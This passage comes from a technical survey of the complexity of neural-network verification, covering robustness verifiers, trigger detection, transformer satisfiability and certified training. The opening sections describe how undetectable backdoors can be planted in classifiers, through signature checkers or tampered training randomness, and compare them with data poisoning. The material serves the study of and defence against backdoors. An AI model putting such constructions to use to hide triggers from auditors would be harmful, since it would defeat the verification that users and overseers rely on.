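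One of their constructions uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The company adds a signature checker that reverses the classifier's decision when a few minor digits of the application form a valid signature of the rest. If the bank can only run the classifier, it has no feasible way to find even one input where the checker changes the decision, but it might notice the checker if it can read the weights.

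Another construction also hides the backdoor from people who can read the weights. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. For networks with one hidden layer of random ReLUs, telling the backdoored network from an honestly trained one is as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in random data. Cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm can solve this problem.

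NP-hardness does not establish how common the hard networks are. The backdoor theorem gives attackers a procedure they can repeat as often as they like to produce networks on which every efficient test does barely better than guessing. But the theorem requires stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP, since random instances of particular problems must be hard, and it covers only particular constructions. Wurm points out that neither result implies the other.

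Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers, but an attacker can plant undetectable backdoors in them. Then no sound polynomial-time verifier could regularly certify the honestly trained classifiers as robust. Every input to a backdoored classifier has a nearby input that fools it, so a sound verifier would never certify one. If the verifier regularly certified the honestly trained classifiers, it could be used to tell the two apart, which contradicts undetectability.

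The proofs do not yet apply to large trained models in a practical form. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 constructions that withstand inspection of the weights cover only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models but relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is still too slow to use. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a construction in which even a detector with unlimited computing power cannot tell backdoored networks from honest ones. This is possible only if honest networks of that kind have similar weak points, which the attacker's key makes easy to find.

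A more familiar way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds mislabelled examples to the training set. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoning cannot give this kind of protection if the secret rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels. The model then learns the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many examples can learn it by running the same training. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, rules that were easy to plant were also easy to recover. With a rule designed to be hard to learn, both the attack and the recovery stayed at chance level. The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, though, and these may be hard to get. The result does not cover the 2022 backdoors, because they enter through the random numbers or the weights.

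A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n but is wrong on 15 per cent of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. The program receives only random-looking inputs, so an attacker who has corrupted the answer for one particular x and y gains little. Repeating this and taking the majority answer makes errors rare. The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to certain simple functions, such as linear functions and polynomials. Judging whether a text is dangerous has no obvious structure of this kind.

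### Where verification may be easier

The best argument for optimism comes from SAT solvers, programs that decide whether logical formulas have a solution. Engineers routinely use them to check chips and software, with formulas that can have millions of variables. When a solver's guesses lead to a contradiction, it identifies the guesses responsible and adds a clause that rules out that combination. The problem is NP-complete, and the same programs can still stall on a 380-variable formula stating that 20 pigeons fit into 19 holes with no two sharing a hole. Industrial formulas evidently have structure that the solvers exploit, although nobody has a complete account of it.

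Trained networks may also have useful structure, but that structure is harder to identify. Engineers build chips from modules with limited connections between them, whereas a typical network layer connects every unit to every unit in the next. Removing most of the connections would not be enough in general, because the hard networks of Froese and colleagues with one hidden layer already have only a few small nonzero weights per ReLU. A small number of linear regions that are easy to list would help, but Froese and colleagues say it is unclear whether networks trained on real data have this property.

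Designers can also choose an architecture that is easier to check. An input-convex network has no negative weights after its first layer, which makes its output a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of the input. A single linear program can then find the lowest output over a box of inputs, without searching over which ReLUs are on. The program replaces each equation y = max(0, s) with the two inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ s. This doesn't change the minimum, because a larger y can never lower the output.

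Finding the highest output of an input-convex network is still hard. Soltanalian describes a network that adds up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over the connected pairs of points in a graph, using two ReLUs for each pair. The network is input-convex because all its output weights are positive. When every input is between 0 and 1, its maximum output is the largest number of connections that can run between two groups when the graph's points are divided in two, and computing that number is NP-hard. An input-convex design therefore makes it easy to prove a lower bound on the output, but not an upper bound.

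The difficulty of computing a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, also depends on how one measures input change. If it is the sum of the changes to all the inputs, Froese and colleagues can compute the constant for an input-convex network with d inputs by solving 2d linear programs, or 6,144 for a small colour image. If it is the largest change to any single input, as in the usual definition of local robustness, their method needs $2^d$ linear programs, or about $10^{925}$ for the same image.

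Verification is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of ReLUs that can be either active or inactive over the permitted inputs, since only those add activation patterns to the search. Training can help by keeping this number small, as certified training can do by rewarding a network for being provably robust.

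## Questions harder than robustness: counting, backdoors, changed weights and transformers

A robustness verifier checks whether a fixed network has at least one input that violates its specification. The network's owner may also want to know how many inputs fail, whether a supplier has planted a trigger that overrides every answer, or whether the network stays safe when a fault changes its weights. These questions belong to complexity classes that theorists believe are harder than NP and co-NP. For transformers that may read texts of any length, some questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case.

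### Counting the violations

A verifier reports "violated" whether a network fails on one input in a trillion or on nearly all of them. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, propose a more informative figure, the violation rate, which is the share of permitted inputs that violate the specification. Counting them requires a finite number of inputs, so they round each number in an input to a fixed number of decimal places. Their example network takes two numbers between 0 and 1. In steps of 0.01, that makes 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible inputs, of which 8,951 violate the specification, a rate of 87.7 per cent.

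The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of the problems of counting how many certificates an NP question has. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting violations is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem in that class. As they point out, this doesn't follow from the NP-completeness of finding one violation. The translation from 3-SAT must also preserve the number of solutions. The 17-node network built from (a or b or not c) and (not a or b or c) preserves it if the inputs can only be 0 or 1. Six of the eight possible inputs satisfy the formula, and the output reaches 2 on exactly those six.

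Their exact method repeatedly calls an ordinary verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains a violation, and then whether it contains an acceptable input. If it contains both, the method cuts the box in half and repeats both checks on each half. Eventually every box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and adding up the unsafe ones gives the count. The number of boxes grows so quickly that the paper calls the method intractable even for moderately large networks.

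Estimating the count to within a fixed percentage is also hard because, as with a network's largest output, the estimate would reveal whether the true value is zero. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) shows that no fast randomised method can do this unless NP equals RP, the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time without ever answering "yes" wrongly. The result holds even for binarized networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1.

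The program NPAQ therefore relies on a SAT solver. It randomly divides the violations into small groups of roughly equal size, has the solver list one group, and multiplies that group's count by the number of groups to estimate the total. It finished 97.1 per cent of 1,056 problems within 24 hours each, on binarized networks with at most 51,410 parameters. A trillion-parameter model is about 20 million times as large as the largest of these. Random sampling takes far less computation if a fixed absolute error is acceptable, but it provides little information about very rare failures.

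Baluta and colleagues also used NPAQ on backdoored image classifiers to count how many images with a known trigger receive the attacker's chosen label. The attack's success rate on test images could differ significantly from its rate over all images with the trigger. A defender usually doesn't know the trigger, which makes the problem harder.

### Triggers and the order of quantifiers

Two statements about a classifier and small patches of pixels sound alike:

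- For every image there is a patch that makes the classifier answer "7".
- There is a patch that makes the classifier answer "7" on every image.

The first statement allows a different patch for each image. The second describes a backdoor, because the same patch works on every image. The statements differ only in the order of the quantifiers "for every" and "there is".

The polynomial hierarchy sorts problems by how often the quantifiers "there is" and "for every" alternate. NP ("there is") and co-NP ("for every") form its first level. The second level consists of $\Sigma_2^P$, for questions of the form "is there an A such that for every B…", and $\Pi_2^P$, for questions of the form "for every A, is there a B such that…". Wurm uses the general form of Sontag's theorem to place questions about piecewise-linear networks at the level their quantifiers indicate, provided the quantifiers range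 over inputs.

Repeating a quantifier doesn't raise the level, because two unknown inputs can be treated as one longer input. For example, regulators may require that a credit-risk score never fall when a risk factor rises. Checking this means comparing every pair of applicants who differ only in that factor, so "for every" appears twice. Wurm shows that this problem, like robustness, is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, and that an existing verifier can handle it when given two copies of the network. The same is true of checking that an output does not depend on a secret part of the input. A weaker privacy requirement is that for every input from one group there is an input from another with nearly the same output. This combines "for every" with "there is", and Wurm conjectures that checking it is complete for $\Pi_2^P$.

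Detecting a trigger is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete if its pixels take values from a finite list. Even confirming that a given trigger works on every image is co-NP-complete. A three-by-three patch of black and white pixels has only 512 candidates, so 512 runs of a complete verifier are enough to decide whether a trigger exists. A ten-by-ten patch has about 10³⁰ candidates. No method can replace the search with a polynomial number of robustness checks unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, meaning that its higher levels contain no additional problems, which most theorists doubt. Exact counting is at least as hard as any problem in the hierarchy, because Toda proved in 1991 that an algorithm able to get exact counts in a single step could solve all of them in polynomial time.

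Wurm's proof relies on the finite list of pixel values. In his network, an input of ½ makes both a variable and its negation count as false. The formula (u or not u or u) is true whether u is true or false, but at u = ½ the network outputs 0, as if the formula were false. A clean network then appears to have a trigger. Wurm suggests that this effect may explain why scanners that search for triggers by following gradients sometimes report ones that nobody planted. His evidence is a single artificial formula, so the idea still needs testing on trained networks. Whether detection is equally hard for continuous triggers remains open.

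Wurm's definition also requires the trigger to work on every permitted input, but an attacker might accept one that works on 95 per cent of them. Finding that kind of trigger involves both searching for candidates and counting the inputs on which each one works, and Wurm notes that nobody has classified the counting versions of these problems. His theorem covers only the worst case, unlike the cryptographic results on undetectable backdoors.

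### When the weights can change

Radiation or a deliberate attack can alter weights held in memory, and on analog chips every weight differs slightly from its intended value. Verifying a network against such faults means checking whether any combination of altered weights and permitted inputs gives an unacceptable output. Both quantifiers are existential, so the problem appears to be in NP.

It probably doesn't, because unknowns are now multiplied together. Suppose a network has no ReLUs, its input is fixed at 1, and two successive units multiply by the same weight θ, so the output is θ². If a fault can move θ anywhere between 1 and 2, the output is exactly 2 only when θ = √2, which is irrational. Longer chains produce higher powers of θ. When the weights are constants, equations like this never arise, and a linear program finds any violation in a network without ReLUs.

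Wurm proves that the problem is complete for ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals, even for networks without ReLUs. This class consists of problems no harder than deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It contains NP and lies within PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory in any amount of time. The theorem holds even if the tolerances shrink as any fixed power of the number of parameters, so tighter manufacturing doesn't remove the difficulty. The theorem also rules out the usual approach of complete verifiers, which is to encode the problem as a mixed-integer linear program of polynomial size, unless ∃ℝ equals NP.

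The proof uses some weights in two places, as convolutional layers do. Wurm leaves open the cases where each weight is used only once or only one weight is faulty. The result also assumes that weights can vary continuously. An eight-bit weight can take only 256 values, even after bit flips, so a certificate can list the altered weights along with the activation pattern, and the problem is in NP again.

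### Smooth activations

Products of unknowns also appear indirectly when a network uses a curved activation function such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For the usual sigmoidal functions, reachability is ∃ℝ-hard even with fixed weights, according to results that Wurm cites from his earlier work.

No known algorithm settles every exact question about sigmoid networks. In 1948, Tarski published an algorithm that decides the truth of every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison and quantifiers. He asked whether such an algorithm still exists when the exponential function is added, and the question remains open. That algorithm would also verify sigmoid networks, because their specifications can be written as statements of this extended kind. Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that it exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about algebraic relations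 between exponentials, is true.

The difficulty lies in borderline cases. Calculating a network's largest output to more and more digits eventually shows whether it is above or below the limit, but if it exactly equals the limit, the calculation may never end. Bournez and colleagues studied a version of the problem that avoids this by accepting either answer in borderline cases.

### Rounded arithmetic

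On a real computer every number has finitely many bits, so a verifier could in principle try every input. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) studies quantised networks, which save computation by using numbers of perhaps four to eight bits. It proves that verifying them is PSPACE-hard when the specification is a bit-vector formula, which can refer to individual bits of the output, and concludes that quantised networks are harder to verify than idealised ones.

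Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, show that this conclusion is too broad. If the network is already quantised, verification is NP-complete for both linear and bit-vector specifications. If the problem instead gives the number of bits separately, as an ordinary number, verification is still NP-complete for linear specifications but reaches PSPACE for bit-vector ones.

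The reason is that a short numeral can specify an enormous bit width. A width written as "1,000,000" takes only seven digits but allows numbers a million bits long. The 2017 translation from 3-SAT needs only ordinary numbers, but Henzinger and colleagues start from formulas with any number of alternating quantifiers, where the right value for one variable may depend on k others. Recording that dependence takes a table of 2ᵏ entries, which their network stores in a single number. For k = 40, that number has about a trillion bits. The PSPACE result therefore has little bearing on eight-bit networks.

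Alsmann and colleagues infer that verifiers for quantised networks are feasible without asymptotic overhead compared with existing ones. NP-completeness alone doesn't guarantee this, since NP-complete problems can differ greatly in how long they take to solve. Fixed-point arithmetic turns a ReLU's smooth slope into many flat steps, which Henzinger and colleagues say make methods based on linear programming extremely inefficient. Their own techniques ran up to a thousand times faster than earlier tools for quantised networks.

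### Transformers and texts of any length

An image classifier takes inputs of a fixed size, but a transformer can in principle read a text of any length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) consider transformers that read a text once and accept or reject it. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether such a transformer accepts at least one text, and the emptiness problem is to decide whether it accepts none. If the transformer accepts exactly the texts that violate a specification, the specification holds when the transformer accepts none.

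Satisfiability is undecidable for transformers with exact arithmetic and sufficiently expressive attention and position encodings, so no algorithm, however slow, answers correctly for all of them. This remains true even if the number of bits used to represent each number grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Sound but incomplete verifiers are still possible.

A much simpler design is enough. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, prove undecidability for transformers with two softmax attention layers and no information about the order of the tokens. An attention layer that weights all positions equally computes what share of the text each token makes up, and later layers can compare polynomials in the token counts. A transformer can therefore accept exactly the texts in which the numbers x, y and z of three tokens satisfy

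x³ + y³ = z³ + 42.

The first solution, which Booker and Sutherland found in 2019, would take a text of about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ tokens. Matiyasevich settled Hilbert's tenth problem in 1970 by proving that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. It follows that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary transformer of this kind accepts at least one text.

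*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) proves that satisfiability is also undecidable for state space models, a rival architecture that processes text through a running linear summary instead of attention.

With a fixed number of bits per value, the problem becomes decidable but stays very hard. Sälzer and colleagues (2024) show that satisfiability is then NEXPTIME-hard if the position encodings are arbitrary. NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP in which certificates and checking time may be exponential. In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study fixed-precision transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other. They prove that emptiness and equivalence (whether two transformers accept the same texts) are both EXPSPACE-complete for these transformers. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable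 with exponential memory.

Their proof exploits how much a small transformer can describe. Imagine a text made of cells, each with an n-bit address, a symbol and a separator. By attending to the previous separator, the transformer can check that the addresses count upwards and then start again at zero. Each cycle is a row of 2ⁿ cells. By attending to the latest earlier cell with the same address, it can also compare each cell with the one above it. These comparisons are enough to require that each row, read as a binary number with 2ⁿ digits, be one more than the row before. If the first row must be all zeros and the last all ones, the shortest acceptable text has

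$$2^{2^n}$$

rows. For n = 4, that is 65,536 rows of 16 cells, or about 6.3 million symbols. For n = 10 it is about 10³⁰⁸ rows, while the transformer grows only polynomially with n.

A finite automaton reads one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in. If it accepts any text, it accepts one no longer than its number of states, because a longer run must revisit a state and the loop can be cut out. An automaton that accepts the same texts as the transformer therefore needs at least $2^{2^n}$ states. Emptiness and equivalence are easy to check for deterministic automata, but an automaton converted from a transformer can be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer.

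These lower bounds mean that no polynomial-time algorithm can decide emptiness for these transformers, even if P equals NP, because NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE provably contain problems outside P.

| Problem | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Does any input violate a linear specification of a ReLU network? | NP-complete | Sälzer and Lange |
| How many inputs violate it? | #P-complete | Marzari and colleagues; #P-hard for binarized networks, Baluta and colleagues |
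| Is there a trigger, with pixels from a finite list, that works on every input? | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | Wurm |
| Can altered weights and some input cause a violation? | ∃ℝ-complete | Wurm |
| Does any input violate a bit-vector specification of a quantised network? | NP-complete | Alsmann and colleagues |
| The same, with the bit-width given separately | PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers | Henzinger and colleagues (hardness); Alsmann and colleagues (upper bound) |
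| Does a transformer with exact arithmetic accept any text? | Undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues, 2024; Sälzer and colleagues, 2025 |
| The same, with fixed precision and arbitrary position encodings | NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer and colleagues, 2024 |
| The same, with fixed precision and attention to one position at a time | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |

Deployed language models have a fixed context window, the maximum number of tokens they can read at once. Sälzer and colleagues also analysed this case in 2024. If the window's full length counts towards the problem's size, satisfiability is NP-complete for their expressive class. The certificate is the text itself, which can be checked with one run of the transformer. If the problem states the limit as an ordinary number, satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete, again because a short numeral can allow a very long text. The full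 length is the more natural measure for a real model, which must process every token in its window.

The undecidability and EXPSPACE-hardness results therefore depend on allowing texts longer than any context window. Limiting the length puts the problem in the same complexity class as ReLU verification, but exhaustive search is infeasible even for prompts of 20 tokens.

Bergsträßer and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed on whether training produces transformers with the enormous counters used in the EXPSPACE proof. They suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot contain such counters. For one restricted kind, where each position attends only to earlier ones and ties go to the earliest, they have already brought emptiness checking down to an exponential-time search for a certificate.

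## How verifiers work and where their running time grows

Verification programs first compute an outer bound on the network's output, which is quick and sometimes enough for a proof. If the bound is too loose, they split the problem into cases and bound each case separately, so they rarely go through activation patterns one by one. The running time depends on how long each bound takes to compute and how many cases need one.

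A network with two ReLUs is enough to show each step. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and its output is

$$f(x) = \max(0,\,x) - 2\max(0,\,x-0.5).$$

The specification is that f(x) never exceeds 0.6, where f = a − 2b, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x − 0.5). The output is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1, so the specification holds. A reader can check this by drawing the graph, but that is impossible for a network with thousands of inputs.

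### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation computes lower and upper bounds on every unit's value, layer by layer. Here a lies between 0 and 1. The input to b lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so b lies between 0 and 0.5. Within these ranges, the output is largest when a = 1 and b = 0, which gives f ≤ 1. This is too loose to prove a bound of 0.6.

No single input produces that combination, because a reaches 1 only at x = 1, where b is 0.5. Intervals record the range of each unit but not how the units vary together. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) note in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of training methods, that this error grows exponentially with the network's depth.

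The cost is very low. If the inputs to a layer lie between l and u, its totals lie within

$$W\,\frac{l+u}{2} + c \;\pm\; |W|\,\frac{u-l}{2},$$

where W holds the weights, c holds the biases and |W| is W without its minus signs. That takes two matrix multiplications where a forward pass takes one, so in a network made of such layers an interval pass costs about 4N FLOPs for N parameters. Even with a trillion parameters this would be cheap. The trouble is that the resulting bounds would usually be far too wide to prove anything.

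### Triangles and lines

A verifier needs to approximate only the undecided ReLUs (called "unstable" in the verification literature), which can be either on or off within the permitted set. Both ReLUs in the example are undecided.

For an undecided ReLU with output y and input z between l and u, the graph is a bent line, and the smallest convex region around it is a triangle:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

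The top edge of the triangle for a is (x + 1)/2, and the bottom edges for b are 0 and x − 0.5. Together they give

$$f(x) \le \frac{x+1}{2} - 2\max(0,\,x-0.5),$$

which is largest at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.75. This improves on 1 because both ReLUs now depend on the same x. It still isn't enough, since the triangle allows a to be 0.75 at x = 0.5, where its real value is 0.5.

Linear programming finds the best bound that the triangles allow. However, each triangle needs limits l and u on its ReLU's input, and finding the tightest limits takes two more linear programs per ReLU, each covering all the layers before that ReLU.

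Linear bound propagation, the method of the CROWN family of verifiers, avoids linear programs by keeping only one line above each ReLU and one below. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line is αz, and any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid. For the example this gives

$$f(x) \le \frac{x+1}{2} - 2\alpha(x-0.5) = (0.5-2\alpha)\,x + 0.5 + \alpha.$$

A straight line is highest at one end of the interval, so the bound is |0.5 − 2α| + 0.5 + α. It equals 1 at α = 0, 0.75 at α = 0.25 and 3 at α = 1. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual rule as choosing 0 or 1 according to l and u. In this example, the better of those two choices is no better than using intervals. A refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by following gradients, much as training adjusts weights, and can reach 0.75 without solving a linear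 program. Every slope along the way gives a sound bound, so α-CROWN can stop at any time.

To bound one unit, the program starts there and works back to the input, replacing each ReLU with its upper or lower line according to the sign of the weight in front of it. This takes about as much arithmetic as running the layers before that unit. But the lines depend on l and u, so the program must repeat the procedure for every hidden unit. Each unit needs an upper and a lower bound, and each bound crosses half the network on average, so the total is roughly one forward pass per unit. Ten layers of 1,000 units need about 10,000 forward passes. Doubling the width multiplies the arithmetic by eight, compared with four for an interval pass, and every round of slope adjustment adds more.

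### Integer variables

Mixed-integer programming describes the network exactly. Each undecided ReLU gets a variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and the constraints

$$y \ge 0,\quad y \ge z,\quad y \le u\,\delta,\quad y \le z - l\,(1-\delta).$$

Setting δ = 1 forces y = z, and setting δ = 0 forces y = 0. A general-purpose solver such as Gurobi can then search for the highest output. If δ could take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints would describe exactly the triangle, so a solver that first ignores the whole-number requirement gets an initial upper bound of 0.75 in the example. It then has to set each δ to 0 or 1. The two δs have four combinations, but one is impossible because b can't be on while a is off.

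### Branch and bound

Most current verifiers combine cheap bounds with case splitting. In the example, suppose the program splits on a. If a is off, then f = −2b, which is at most 0. If a is on, then a = x, and the linear bound becomes

$$f(x) \le x - 2\alpha(x-0.5) = (1-2\alpha)\,x + \alpha.$$

At α = 0.5 this equals 0.5 for every x. Both cases are below 0.6, so the proof is complete, and 0.5 is also the true maximum. The program did not need to split b into on and off cases.

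The amount of splitting a problem needs depends on its margin. If the limit were 0.8 instead of 0.6, the first bound of 0.75 would have proved the property with no splits. If the bounds become tight enough only after the program has fixed k ReLUs along every branch, it must bound $2^k$ subproblems. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) estimates that the worst case takes $2^U$ times as long as one bounding pass, where U is the number of undecided ReLUs. Each ReLU that tighter bounds can settle in advance halves the worst case. Permitting a larger change to the image increases U, even for the same network.

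A verifier can instead split the input ranges. Halving each range gives 32 boxes for an aircraft controller with five inputs, which is manageable, but $2^{3072}$ boxes for a small colour image with 3,072 values. When there are few inputs, the number of linear regions, which Froese and colleagues use, also limits the number of cases.

The verifier α,β-CROWN bounds many subproblems at once on a graphics processor and adjusts the slopes. The β in its name handles the constraints that come from splitting. In the case where a is on, x must be at least 0, but a line drawn over the whole interval from −1 to 1 ignores that constraint. With α = 1, for example, the line is 1 − x, which reaches 2 at x = −1, outside the case. Adding βx for any β ≥ 0 keeps the bound valid within the case, because x is never negative there. With β = 1, the line becomes the constant 1. The program adjusts α and β together.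 According to its developers' account in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it also adds cutting planes, extra inequalities that remove impossible combinations, and uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Better bounds mean fewer splits, but there is a limit to how good a bound many methods can reach without splitting. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied a large family of methods that relax each activation function separately. They showed that on ReLU networks none of these methods can beat the linear program built from the triangles. To compute that limit, they solved linear programs for every neuron, using a cluster of 1,000 machines. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years.

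The table gives results for two digit classifiers, each with only 200 ReLUs in two hidden layers. The figures are the share of test images that the network misclassifies after some change of at most 0.1 to each pixel, where black is 0 and white is 1. An attack gives a lower bound on this share, and proofs of robustness give an upper bound.

| Training method | Attack: at least | Mixed-integer solver, one-hour limit | Triangle linear programs: at most | Fast linear bounds: at most |
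|---|---|---|---|---|
| On adversarial examples | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On linear bounds | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The best possible triangle bound closes only about 10 points of a 55-point gap for the network trained on adversarial examples. The exact solver does much better but leaves 18 per cent of the images unsettled, even though the network is tiny by modern standards. The barrier makes little difference for the other network. In a separate test on ten digit images, the largest change the relaxations could certify was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest successful attack, except on networks trained on linear bounds, where the gap was narrower.

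The barrier applies to methods that use only each ReLU's total z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes a tighter relaxation that handles one ReLU together with the separate inputs that make up its total. Its fast algorithm verified more than the strongest possible method subject to the barrier.

Another way out might be to design or train a network so that the triangle bounds come out exact. For functions of one input this is often possible. Baader and colleagues proved that it is impossible for something as simple as the larger of two numbers. A network can compute max(x, y) as y + max(0, x − y). When x and y lie between 0 and 1, the triangle gives

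$$\max(x,y) \le y + \frac{x-y+1}{2} = \frac{x+y+1}{2},$$

which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the larger of the two numbers is never above 1. No finite ReLU network that computes this function gets exact triangle bounds on every box of inputs, however many units it has. Spending more computation on the same relaxation can't close such a gap. Splitting closes it at once, since the output is x in one case and y in the other.

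Relaxing several ReLUs together is stronger. It gives exactly 0.5 for the example f, and it can bound max(x, y) exactly too. But Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that this approach also has a barrier, even with every ReLU in a layer treated jointly. In their example, two ReLUs output (0, 2) for one input and (2, 0) for another. Any convex region that contains both points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), which no input produces. The later layers compute

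$$|u_1-1| + |u_2-1|$$

from those two outputs. This is 0 at (1, 1) but at least 1 at every point the network can reach, so the lower bound is wrong by at least 1. Larger output weights make the error as large as one likes. Relaxing many layers together doesn't remove the problem unless the relaxation covers the whole network. For any fixed fraction below that, the authors can insert layers that pass their values along unchanged until the relaxation no longer spans the critical part. The proofs are computer-checked.

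They conclude that relaxations should serve as one step inside branch and bound, and that stronger relaxations would reduce the number of cases. With the best possible layer-by-layer relaxation, the worst-case number of cases is never higher than with single-neuron bounds, and in one example it is exponentially lower. That comparison assumes that the single-neuron method keeps splitting until every ReLU is decided, but practical verifiers stop as soon as a bound proves the specification, as in the example where b stayed undecided. The stronger bounds also take much more computation, so reducing the number of cases may not reduce the running time. Tests of stronger relaxations still use small networks. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026), which uses curved as well as flat constraints, includes tests on a network of about 1.05 million parameters.

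### Reusing bounds to remove cases

After each split, the limits l and u on the hidden units could be tighter because fewer inputs remain, but recomputing them takes too long. Zhou and colleagues report that a full pass can take 10 seconds per subproblem on a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 units. Verifiers therefore tend to compute the limits once and keep them, which leaves the triangles larger than necessary in every later subproblem.

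Clip-and-Verify tightens the limits using lines the verifier has already calculated. In the example, the line for α = 0 is (x + 1)/2, which is at most 0.6 for every x up to 0.2, so that part of the interval needs no more work. On the rest, from 0.2 to 1, a is always on, and the linear bound with α = 0.5 gives f ≤ 0.5, which completes the proof without a split. The line for α = 0.25 gave a better bound over the whole interval, but it is flat at 0.75, so it can't rule out any inputs.

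The method has two versions. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box of inputs and updates all the hidden limits from stored lines, which takes about 0.3 seconds instead of 10 on the network above. Complete clipping tightens the limits of selected units directly by solving a small optimisation problem for each. With one constraint and n inputs, the program can solve this problem exactly by sorting n numbers. With several constraints, it improves one multiplier at a time. In one comparison, this took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi, with similar accuracy.

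Zhou and colleagues tested complete clipping inside α,β-CROWN on three sets of competition problems: stability proofs for neural controllers (lsnc), the ACAS Xu aircraft networks (acasxu), and networks used in computer systems (nn4sys).

| Problems | Subproblems without clipping | Subproblems with complete clipping | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142,293,985 | 5,334,421 | 115 s | 84 s |
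| acasxu | 7,154,387 | 1,533,068 | 281 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4,440,252 | 2,141,288 | 1,581 s | 2,846 s |

On lsnc, the number of subproblems fell by 96 per cent but the running time fell by only 27 per cent, because each remaining subproblem took about 20 times as long. On nn4sys, the number of subproblems halved but the running time rose by 80 per cent. Relaxed clipping was faster there, at 1,166 seconds, even though it left slightly more subproblems. The number of subproblems alone is therefore a poor measure of running time. Clipping helped most on harder problems about the stability of a simulated drone, which the verifier solved with complete clipping but could not solve within three days without clipping.

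### Training networks that are easier to verify

How loose a bound is depends on how the network computes its function, and a different network can compute the same one. For x between −1 and 1,

$$g(x) = \max\big(0,\; 0.5 - \max(0,\,x-0.5) - \max(0,\,0.5-x)\big)$$

has exactly the same values as f. The two inner ReLUs are never negative, so plain interval bounds give g ≤ 0.5 straight away. One interval pass now proves what took slope adjustment and two cases for f.

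Certified training searches for such weights. For each training image, it computes bounds on the scores over all permitted changes, assumes the lowest score for the right answer and the highest for every other answer, and adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting loss. Interval bounds usually work better in training than tighter bounds do. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes this to discontinuities in the tighter bounds, which make the loss harder to minimise. Training on interval bounds alone restricts the network heavily, so recent methods mix the interval loss with the loss on adversarial examples.

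The networks are less accurate on ordinary images. CTBENCH reports the results below for MTL-IBP, one of the strongest mixed methods. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has many more classes. A change of 1/255 is one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

| Images and largest change per pixel | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, certified training | Correct and proved robust |
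|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.18% | 98.37% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
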